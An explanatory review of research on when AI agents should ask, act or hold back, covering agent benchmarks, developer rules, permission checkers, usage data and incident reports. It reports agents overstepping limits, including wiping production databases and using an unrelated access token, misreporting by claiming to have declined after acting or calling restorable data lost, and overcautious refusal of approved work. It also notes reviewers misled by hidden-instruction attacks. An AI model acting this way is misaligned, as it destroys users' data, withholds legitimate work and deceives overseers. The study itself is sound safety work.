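The simulated human in HiL-Bench answers immediately, so an agent never has to decide whether a question is worth hours of waiting or find other work in the meantime. The answers are also always correct. If a real developer gave the right answer 95% of the time, an agent that asked four perfect questions would get four right answers only 81% of the time.

In other ways, the simulated human is harder to work with than a real one. In a check against human labels, the language model that plays this role recognized 91% of valid questions, so about one good question in eleven would get the reply "irrelevant question". A colleague would ask what the agent meant, or mention something the agent hadn't asked about. How much users volunteer can also determine whether a method helps or hurts. Zhang and colleagues found that a budget of one question with the review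 step raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what it asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points with the original, more forthcoming users.

HiL-Bench also excludes every gap that an agent could fill with a reasonable assumption. Its scores are easy to interpret because a lucky guess almost never passes. But asking is always right when the agent reaches a planted gap, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would proceed without asking when a reasonable assumption is good enough. An agent tuned to do well on it might interrupt people to ask about details it could reasonably assume, such as port numbers.

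Every missing detail also counts the same. A wrong guess about a text separator or about which records to remove would fail the task and do no other damage. Ji and colleagues found that vague instructions mainly make agents guess, but only tests that vary the potential harm can show whether agents guess less when a mistake would be permanent.

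## Tests of agents facing harmful or irreversible actions

Chow's rule implies that an agent equally sure of two actions should ask more readily about the one that could do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested whether coding agents behave this way. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench (July 2026), has 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They modelled these on real incidents, security flaws and documented tool behavior, and each has one correct action.

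The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each task, 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely she identifies its target, and how far a mistake would spread. The same action affects a low-impact system in some versions and, in others, a shared or production system where a mistake would reach other people and nobody could undo it.

### Danger alone prompts few questions

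The agents acted in 65.5% of the contained runs and 64.0% of the far-reaching ones. For most agents, an unclear target made much more difference than whether the run was contained or far-reaching. OpenCode, in the table, is software that can run different companies' models as coding agents.

| | Acted, contained | Acted, far-reaching | Acted, exact target | Acted, vaguest target | Asked, all runs |
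|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 50% | 47% | 65% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 49% | 46% | 64% | 39% | 38% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 47% | 49% | 52% | 44% | 32% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 60% | 55% | 65% | 52% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83% | 83% | 83% | 81% | 2% |

DeepSeek-v4 has extra weight in the overall figures. With equal weight for all five set-ups, the agents acted in 58% of contained runs and 56% of far-reaching ones, still a very small difference.

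Questions became steadily more common as the target grew vaguer, but danger had a weaker effect. Claude Code asked in 42% of runs where the possible damage was contained and 47% of runs where it was far-reaching, which Ji and colleagues describe as flat. They suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question, because it can see several candidates and ask which one the user means. A production server is a sign of danger, but no particular fact is missing, so the agent needs to ask for approval rather than clarification.

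The agents would have had to ask far more questions to make up for their bad guesses. When the instructions identified the target exactly, the agents did what the user intended and nothing else in 68% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest targets, they still acted in about 60% of runs, but met that standard in only 9% of those.

Overall, the agents changed the wrong object or went beyond the intended scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of all runs, but the share of all runs is between 27% and 46%.

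The test provides limited evidence about caution for several reasons. Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and all three models are now well behind the best. Only the wording of the instructions changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files and services whether the instructions described a contained or a far-reaching action. Ji and colleagues also ran the agents with confirmations switched off, which an agent could reasonably take as a sign that the user didn't want to be interrupted.

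### Acting first and declining afterwards

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures over-asking and under-asking together, using pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing name, a broken tool or a record that contradicts the user. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask a question on the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Choosing at random whether to act earns at most 25% on average.

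Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on 263 pairs in simulated workplaces. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models correctly handled 81% of the tasks where they should have acted, but only 59% of those where they should have held back.

In about half of the pairs, the task is to change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. In the rest, it is only to produce a report. On the tasks they should have declined, models refused or asked in 63% of cases when the task would change something and 62% when it wouldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a rough test of sensitivity to stakes, because the two groups contain different tasks and saving a harmless file counts as a change just as wiring money does.

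In a narrower comparison, as in UnderSpecBench, models responded better to missing details than to danger. One category of pairs covers requests with serious, permanent consequences that the user shows no sign of having considered. On average across the published scores, models got 36% of these pairs right, compared with 51% of pairs in which the request left out a necessary detail.

Some of the high-stakes labels are debatable. In one example, the user asks the agent to post her own salary to a company chat channel, and she may fully understand the consequences. Three reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample of pairs to be well designed, but Liu and colleagues have no scores for people doing the same tasks.

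In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined. GPT-5.1 did this in one in ten of the tasks that would change something. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook on contradictory terms, and seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Falsely reporting that it declined is worse than an ordinary mistake by the agent, because the user then has no reason to check for damage while she can still limit it.

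In another 18% of these runs, the agent withheld the action without saying so. That does no immediate harm, but it puts the user in the same position as the developer whose agent leaves the backups alone and lets the disk fill up.

### A benchmark where models are too cautious

In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) found the opposite problem. They gave models 106 descriptions of an agent about to take an action at work, such as issuing a payment or changing a production system. Each description includes the user's request, the proposed action and the available evidence. The model has to allow the action or hold it, and asking for approval or clarification counts as holding.

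Serdar and Mertayak marked 56 of the actions as cleared and 50 as unsafe. They tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and counted the majority of five attempts as the answer. Models wrongly held 28.1% of the cleared actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

Many of the scenarios come from public scandals. In one, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients, although a legal review has found the method of calculating the debts unlawful. All 30 combinations held the action. In a "mirror" version, the agent is about to send a single debt notice, with signed confirmation that the law permits it, that the recipient's records qualify and that due process was followed. Only six of the 30 allowed it. In another mirror, an increase in a customer's credit limit had passed signed fairness checks, but every combination held it. Overall, models were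 right on 98.5% of the scandals and 63.8% of the mirrors.

These results depend on the labels, which Serdar and Mertayak assigned themselves. They also asked three people to label the scenarios, and the majority label matched theirs on 87.7%. Scoring by the majority label instead raises wrongful holds to 41.1%, lowers wrongful approvals to 0.36%, and shrinks the gap between scandals and mirrors from 35 points to about four. Models still hold too much under this scoring, but most of the evidence that resemblance to a scandal misleads them disappears.

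In 17 scenarios, the testing software also added a risk warning automatically, sometimes because a tool's name contained a harmless word. Leaving out these scenarios lowers the rate of wrongful holds to 19.4%.

The instructions to the models may account for some of the rest. They tell the model to ask only when an action is materially risky, and list "external", "sensitive" and "costly" among the signs of risk. A credit increase is arguably all three, even after it has passed every check, so a model that held it may have been following the instructions. Serdar and Mertayak didn't test other wordings. They work at the company AgentDock and plan to use the benchmark to train models to make these decisions, so they may benefit from a finding that current models need correcting.

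A gate that holds too many actions can still be worth having if unsafe actions are expensive enough. Suppose it handles 500 cleared actions and 500 unsafe ones at these error rates, and each needless hold costs $20 of someone's time. It would make 140 needless holds, costing about $2,800, and let through five unsafe actions. The holds would cost more than those mistakes only if the average mistake cost less than about $560. If only ten of the 1,000 actions were unsafe, that threshold would rise to about $56,000, because the gate would make about twice as many needless holds and have only a one-in-ten chance of letting an unsafe action through. But the benchmark deliberately uses difficult cases. Models were right at least 99.5% of the time on its simple control scenarios, so a gate would hold far fewer ordinary actions.

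### Why the results clash

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because some of the same models did poorly on one benchmark and cautiously refused unsafe actions on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 overstepped in more than half of the UnderSpecBench runs in which it acted, but in SteerBench-Work it allowed none of the 50 unsafe actions and held 29% of the cleared actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the AgentAbstain tasks it should have carried out, but held back properly on only 65.4% of those it should not have. In SteerBench-Work, it also allowed no unsafe actions and held between 36% and 41% of the cleared ones.

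The designs are very different, however. SteerBench-Work presents a single decision with the relevant evidence beside it, and the model has to make it. In the other two benchmarks, the agent is in the middle of a task and has to find the evidence, recognize that it matters, and interrupt its work without being told that a decision is due. A model that is very cautious when asked whether an action is safe could still never consider this while working.

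Tests of automatic permission checkers suggest that the evidence a model has matters more than the question it is asked. A permission checker is a separate model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in the user's place, so it always makes a yes-or-no decision, as in SteerBench-Work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the checker in Claude Code's auto mode with AmPermBench, 128 requests written to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. Of the actions that went beyond those limits, 81% took effect. Some were edits to project files, which the checker never examined, but it also approved 70% of the out-of-scope actions that it did examine. It blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

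Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files, and the answer key permits deleting only her own, which the checker had no way to know.

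Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| | Wrongly approved | With the rules stated | Wrongly blocked | With the rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers had become better at telling actions apart, not just stricter. Using a stronger model without the rules made Codex and Qwen Code slightly worse. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, Claude Code approved only one out-of-scope action, but this was because Opus refused to do the detailed review, which the product treats as a block. Wrongly blocked actions in a separate set of harmless tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

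In a further test, Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same checking procedure. The models wrongly approved 58% of out-of-scope actions without the rules and 9% with them. Adding the results of the agent's earlier commands reduced this to 2%, and adding details of each target, such as its owner, reduced it to 1%, the same rate as in SteerBench-Work. Without the rules, the extra information made no overall difference.

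This supports half of the design explanation. Models are good at stopping unsafe actions when they are given the rule and the facts, but a direct question doesn't help much when they lack the rule. A long task also need not make agents careless. When the three products repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But the rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, and few users would write instructions that thorough.

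Other evidence shows that agents also fail by ignoring information they already have. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures happened after the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output. Models got 55% of these pairs right, compared with 36% for requests that were dangerous from the start.

*DMAIC-BENCH* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same failure in newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Its 97 tasks are long statistical projects from industry, in which some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For instance, if a measuring instrument is too unreliable, the agent shouldn't analyze its measurements. In matched decisions, the 13 models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 cases, an agent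 correctly reported that the check had failed and then ran the analysis anyway.

These scores overstate the practical problem, because running a pointless analysis does no damage and an agent might then disregard the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the decisions where they should have stopped, with a margin from 31% to 61%.

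Telling the agents that stopping early was acceptable helped some of them. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy on decisions to stop rose from 17% to 44%, without becoming worse on decisions to continue. The highest-scoring model rose from 23% to 79% on decisions to stop, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on decisions to stop. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that agents assume they are supposed to finish.

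### When a checker does weigh the damage

The clearest sign of sensitivity to stakes comes from Codex's permission checker, which rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

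This behavior is right if the lack of authorization is just another downside to weigh, but all 16 approvals were mistakes if an agent must never act without permission. Yang and colleagues take the stricter view and say that products need to specify how the two ratings combine. The user might well prefer the stricter rule too, since the files that the checker rates as small and replaceable may belong to somebody else.

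### A test that would settle more

Researchers could test the design explanation directly by using the same decisions in every format. They could let an agent work until it is about to take a consequential action, save that moment, and continue from it in three ways:

- The agent simply carries on.
- The agent has to answer "proceed or hold?" first, using only its own record of the work.
- The agent gets the same question with a short summary of the relevant evidence and permissions.

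If agents stop many more unsafe actions once they have to answer the question, their main problem is that nothing prompts them to decide. If they improve only with the summary, they are failing to pick out what matters from a long record. Each unsafe action would need to be paired with a similar action that has been cleared. Otherwise, an agent that had started holding every action would appear to have better judgment. Liu and colleagues propose a related test in which the warning sign appears only after many earlier tool results.

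The same experiment could measure the effect of irreversibility, which none of these benchmarks isolates. Half of the runs would include a working backup that the agent knows about, and the other half would have no backup. The agent would be equally likely to pick the wrong files in both, so any difference in how often it asked would come from whether it could undo a mistake. If agents act about 65% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change would require roughly 1,400 runs of each version.

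### Putting the check outside the agent

Developers can also stop relying on the agent to notice that it should pause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose "informed abstention", in which a program outside the agent intercepts each action before it takes effect. The program makes three checks:

1. It looks for any required detail that is missing, such as which employee should get a bonus. If there is one, the agent asks the user for it.
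2. It checks that the system is in the state the agent assumes, trying up to five more times if the answer is unclear.
3. For actions that commit the user to something, a separate language model reads the conversation and judges whether she has authorized that specific action. This model can't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't talk it into approving.

If a check fails, the program blocks the action and reports the reason. A person then supplies the missing detail, gives permission or takes over.

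Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this in June 2026 with seven models on simulated personnel and server tasks. In 120 scenarios, the agent lacked a detail, a confirmation or permission. In 24 others, it had everything it needed. These are the results for three of the models, without any safety instructions, with written instructions to be careful, and with the external checks:

| | No instructions | Written instructions | External checks |
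|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous actions blocked** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 83% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 76% | 90% |
| **Authorized tasks completed** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 8% | 79% |

Without instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to block 38% of the hazardous actions and failed to complete 71% of the authorized tasks. The same agent can therefore ask too often in some situations and too rarely in others. This makes the conflict between the benchmarks less surprising, since each emphasizes a different result of the same poor judgment.

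Written instructions made GPT-4o refuse nearly everything, including actions the user had explicitly approved. The external checks blocked 88% to 91% of hazardous actions for all seven models and let them complete 75% to 92% of authorized tasks. Llama became safer but completed fewer authorized tasks than before.

The models in this test are all old now, and with only 24 authorized tasks, a single task moves a score by four percentage points. The scenarios also suit the method well, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built them around the same three gaps that the program checks for. A harmful action with every detail filled in and the user's clear approval would pass all three checks. Someone has to list the required details and approval rules for every tool, which is practical for a small set of server commands but much harder for an agent with access to hundreds of services.

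## Records and incidents from deployed agents

Deployed agents handle real files and payments, so a wrong guess can do more harm than in a benchmark, where it only loses points. Their developers have written rules on when they should ask. Usage records show how often agents stop for human input, and users have reported losing data when agents didn't stop.

### What developers tell agents to do

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of silently deciding. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if the bank details have changed.

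The cost rule gives the same answer. Suppose a bill is for $2,000, money sent to the wrong account can't be recovered, and asking a question costs $5. The agent should pay without asking only if the chance of a wrong payment is below 0.25%. For a familiar account, that chance might be one in 10,000, which makes the expected loss 20 cents, so the agent should pay. For a bill of the same amount with changed bank details, if one in 20 such changes is fraudulent, the expected loss is $100, so it should ask.

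Stating an assumption is faster than asking, because the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer. But it protects the user only if she can still reverse the action when she reads it. She can correct a draft report that opens with "I took 'old' to mean the nightly copies", but the same note doesn't help her after a permanent deletion.

In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to take extra care with tool calls that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the October 2026 update moved the principle on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which a user can. The change is defensible because users usually know better than OpenAI what their files are worth and how much they mind being interrupted. The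 danger is that users may waive the principle before they know which files the agent will find.

Under a related rule that does stay at the root level, the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that mistook a production server for a simulation would estimate the loss from a wrong deletion as zero, so it would not ask first, however low its threshold for asking.

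The new Spec also limits how an agent may act on a good guess about the user's wishes. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a person might respond on reflection, but not to treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made", so even a confident prediction doesn't count as approval. OpenAI doesn't want constant questions either. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it expects agents to fill in unspecified details themselves while keeping side effects under control.

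*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, frames the trade-off more directly in terms of time. Stopping for human input can waste a lot of time on a long task, so the document asks Claude to look for ways around this, such as posing a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making choices that are easy to reverse. It also asks for special caution about destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. This is close to a verbal statement of Chow's rule, with the addition from Wang and colleagues that an agent can keep working while it waits.

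The instructions in Claude Code seem to be simpler. An unofficial site reproduces and analyzes what it presents as part of the product's prompt, under the title *Executing Actions with Care*. If a lock file is in the way, the agent should find out which process holds it before deleting it, and when in doubt it should ask. The site summarizes the policy in a grid: the agent may act freely if an action is local and reversible, but should confirm first if it is irreversible or affects anything shared. The stated reason is that pausing does little harm, while an unwanted action can do a great deal.

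That reasoning considers the cost of asking and the loss from a mistake, but leaves out the third quantity in the cost rule, the agent's chance of being right. It also assumes that a pause always does little harm, which isn't true of an overnight job whose owner is asleep.

None of these rules gives a numerical threshold, so each model has to set its own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models' thresholds range from 53% to above 100% when nobody states the costs. OpenAI also says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Records of use are needed to show how the agents behave, since the documents are good evidence only of what the developers want.

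### When Claude Code stops, and why

The most detailed records come from Anthropic's study of agent use in late 2025 and early 2026. The study combines Claude Code sessions with calls to Anthropic's public API, through which other companies use its models. Anthropic can follow the Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but nearly all of them involve software. The API calls cover many more kinds of work, but Anthropic can see only individual tool calls and can't join them into sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

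These were the most common reasons Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The last column roughly matches them to the three things an agent may lack.

| Reason for stopping | Share | What Claude lacked |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user's wishes |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user's wishes |
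| To request credentials or access | 12% | Authority |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | Authority |

Nearly half of the stops were about what the user wanted, and only about one in nine was an approval request. That share is probably low because Claude Code's software already asked users to approve each action by default at the time, so the model had little reason to ask as well.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude drafts a plan before it changes anything, could also affect how often it asks.

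Task length could also explain some of the increase, because complex tasks usually take more steps and so give the agent more chances to ask a question. If one task takes ten times as many steps as another and the agent asks twice as many questions, it has asked less often per step, even though each step may have been harder.

Claude also classified why users interrupted it, and the reasons hint at under-asking. The most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. Claude could have asked for the context before the user interrupted in some of these cases, but in others it may have made a mistake that no question would have prevented. The category doesn't separate the two.

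As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work, and argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

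Monitoring works well for catching an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong module, because the user has time to notice, but it does very little to prevent a one-command deletion that finishes in a second. The experienced users' strategy therefore makes sense for most work, but it still needs something to stop the few actions that nobody can reverse.

### How rare irreversible actions are

Anthropic also had Claude rate about a million tool calls from the public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

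If about 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, an agent that made 500 calls in a day and asked before each irreversible one would ask four times. This would be a much lighter burden than in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, where the rules required more approvals than there were runs, though those rules also covered actions that were compensable or merely hard to recover from.

The figure makes irreversible actions look rarer than they are for users because it counts tool calls rather than tasks. A coding task with 100 small file edits counts 100 times as much as a task with one call to send an email. If each call in a 50-call task had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of such tasks would include at least one irreversible call. In practice, these calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the share would be lower overall but higher in, for example, customer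 service.

The ratings are also rough. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude gave automated cryptocurrency trading an average risk of 2.2 and deploying fixes to live web applications a 3.6, even though developers can often roll back a deployment and trades are usually irreversible. The low score may be reasonable if the trades were simulated, but Anthropic says it can't tell whether they were.

The study doesn't compare how often Claude stopped before reversible and irreversible actions, so it doesn't show whether agents ask more readily when they can't undo a mistake. It breaks down Claude's questions by the complexity of the task, and rates the risk and reversibility of actions in a different set of data. Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, but people check a smaller share of what it does. In the API data, human involvement falls from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on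 complex ones, presumably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

### Sending approvals to a second model

OpenAI responded to this problem in April 2026 by letting a model answer most approval requests. Its coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands. Anything else, including most network access, used to need the user's approval unless the user chose Full Access mode, in which the software enforces no limits.

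*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that frequent approval requests made people less safe. Some users switched to Full Access. A sizable minority inside OpenAI told Codex to allow every command that begins with "python", which permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Others approved commands they didn't understand.

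With Auto-review, a separate agent reviews each request Codex makes to leave the sandbox, considering the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects. The reviewer is supposed to block actions that could do serious or hard-to-reverse harm, but to allow a risky action that the user has explicitly requested. When it denies a request, it gives a reason so that Codex can look for a safer way to continue. After repeated denials, the system stops the run.

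In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about three. Manual approval would have required the user to review all 720, which is the basis for the headline figure that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often.

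Trębacz and colleagues report a 99.1% approval rate, which measures convenience more than safety. They compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the rate shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what a user would allow. If users approve most prompts out of habit, agreement with them is weak evidence that the reviewer's approvals are safe.

Dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so OpenAI created synthetic ones to test safety. The reviewer denied 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes beyond its task by moving data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of attacks that used instructions hidden in content to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. Including attacks that delete or tamper with data lowered that rate to 90.2%. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because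 it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

How good this trade-off is depends on how common overeager actions are, which the tests can't measure. If one in 1,000 requests to leave the sandbox is overeager, then out of 100,000 requests the reviewer would catch about 90 of the 100 bad ones and miss ten. A person who never made a mistake would catch those ten too, but would have to answer nearly 100,000 more prompts, or about 10,000 for each extra catch. At ten seconds per prompt, preventing one more bad action would take about 28 hours. Many mistakes do too little harm to justify that much work. Losing a production database does far more harm, but a real person on her ten-thousandth prompt would probably miss the request that led to it.

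The sandbox boundary also separates actions by how far their effects reach, not by whether they can be undone. Codex can overwrite the only copy of a design inside its designated folder without the reviewer seeing it. Trębacz and colleagues also attacked the system themselves and found that the reviewer could be misled into approving commands, so they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code works in much the same way and is now the default. Read-only actions and edits to project files go ahead automatically, and a separate model checks riskier actions. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to decide.

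When Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026, it reported that the checker blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a set of overeager ones. The overeager actions came from real use, including one in which an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, so they are more realistic than synthetic cases. But there were only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

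In AmPermBench, by contrast, 81% of out-of-scope actions took effect, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's figure suggests how the checker performs on the kinds of overreach Anthropic had already found in its own records, while AmPermBench shows how it performs when the user hasn't stated the limits.

### Three cases of destroyed data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it daily. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

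The agent had been told what it wasn't allowed to do, and Lemkin was in the conversation, so it could have asked him at any point. No missing fact would have made the deletion acceptable. Afterwards, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature did restore it. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

Replit's agent also wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results. A language model produces such explanations after the fact in the same way as any other text, so they are weak evidence of what caused the action. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes that didn't depend on the explanation. The company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

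According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch in April 2026 while working in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions.

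One command deleted the volume, which held the production database and its most recent backups. Railway's interface required no confirmation. The agent's rules prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested, and nobody had mentioned deleting anything. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. Crane at first had only a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered the lost data.

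Here the agent did not know which environments used the volume, and it could have looked that up or asked. If losing the production data would cost $100,000 and asking a question costs $20, then under the cost rule the agent needed to be 99.98% sure to act without asking. No guess about an unfamiliar volume deserves that much confidence. But the agent also had no authority to use the token, and learning more about the volume would not have given it any.

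Clear instructions don't always prevent an agent from doing damage. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reported to OpenAI that Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, was told only to reboot a server but ran unrelated scripts. These destroyed the containers that held the applications and systemd, the program that starts a Linux machine's services. The user estimated the cost at more than $10,000. This is one person's bug report, but if it is accurate, the user needed to see the destructive commands before they ran. Asking what "reboot" meant would not have helped, because the instruction was already clear.

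In all three cases, the agent did something nobody had asked for, so the main problem was that it lacked permission. This fits the benchmarks, in which agents asked about unclear targets much more readily than about dangerous actions. Better calibration would have had a limited effect, because an agent can be confident about an action and still not have permission to take it.

The two recoveries had little to do with the agents' judgment and don't make their decisions any better. Replit could roll the database back and Railway could retrieve deleted data, but in both cases the owner learned this only after the deletion. Neither agent had established before deleting the data that the deletion could be reversed, so both should have treated it as permanent.

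### What logs and incident reports leave out

An agent's log records the questions it asked, but not the times it guessed when it should have asked, because a guess is logged like any other command. Most of these guesses turn out to be right, and nobody reviews them afterward. A company can therefore count its agent's questions precisely without knowing how many more the agent should have asked.

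Over-asking is also hard to identify from logs. If a user answers "yes" to an approval request, the log doesn't show whether she considered it, or whether the agent already had enough information to proceed. A drop in the number of questions is also ambiguous. At Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That is encouraging, but an agent can succeed at a task by taking a risk that happens to work out.

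Incident reports have the opposite problem, because they cover only failures and leave out the times an agent asked a sensible question and nothing went wrong. They also miss many failures. Someone who loses a scratch file, or restores a database from a backup in ten minutes, has little reason to write about it, and a company that loses customer data may have good reasons to keep quiet. Lemkin already had a large audience, and the speed of the data loss made Crane's story memorable, which probably helped both accounts spread.

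The number of such stories is therefore a poor measure of risk. Suppose people run ten million agent sessions in a month. Ten stories could appear because agents destroyed something important in one session in a million and every victim reported it, or because the agents were ten times as dangerous and only a tenth of the victims reported it.

Developers could close part of this gap with records they already have. They could randomly sample moments when an agent acted alone, show reviewers only the information the agent had at the time, and have them judge whether it should have asked. The sample would need to favor irreversible actions heavily, because at a rate of 0.8%, a simple random draw of 10,000 tool calls would contain only about 80 of them, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in how the agent handles them.
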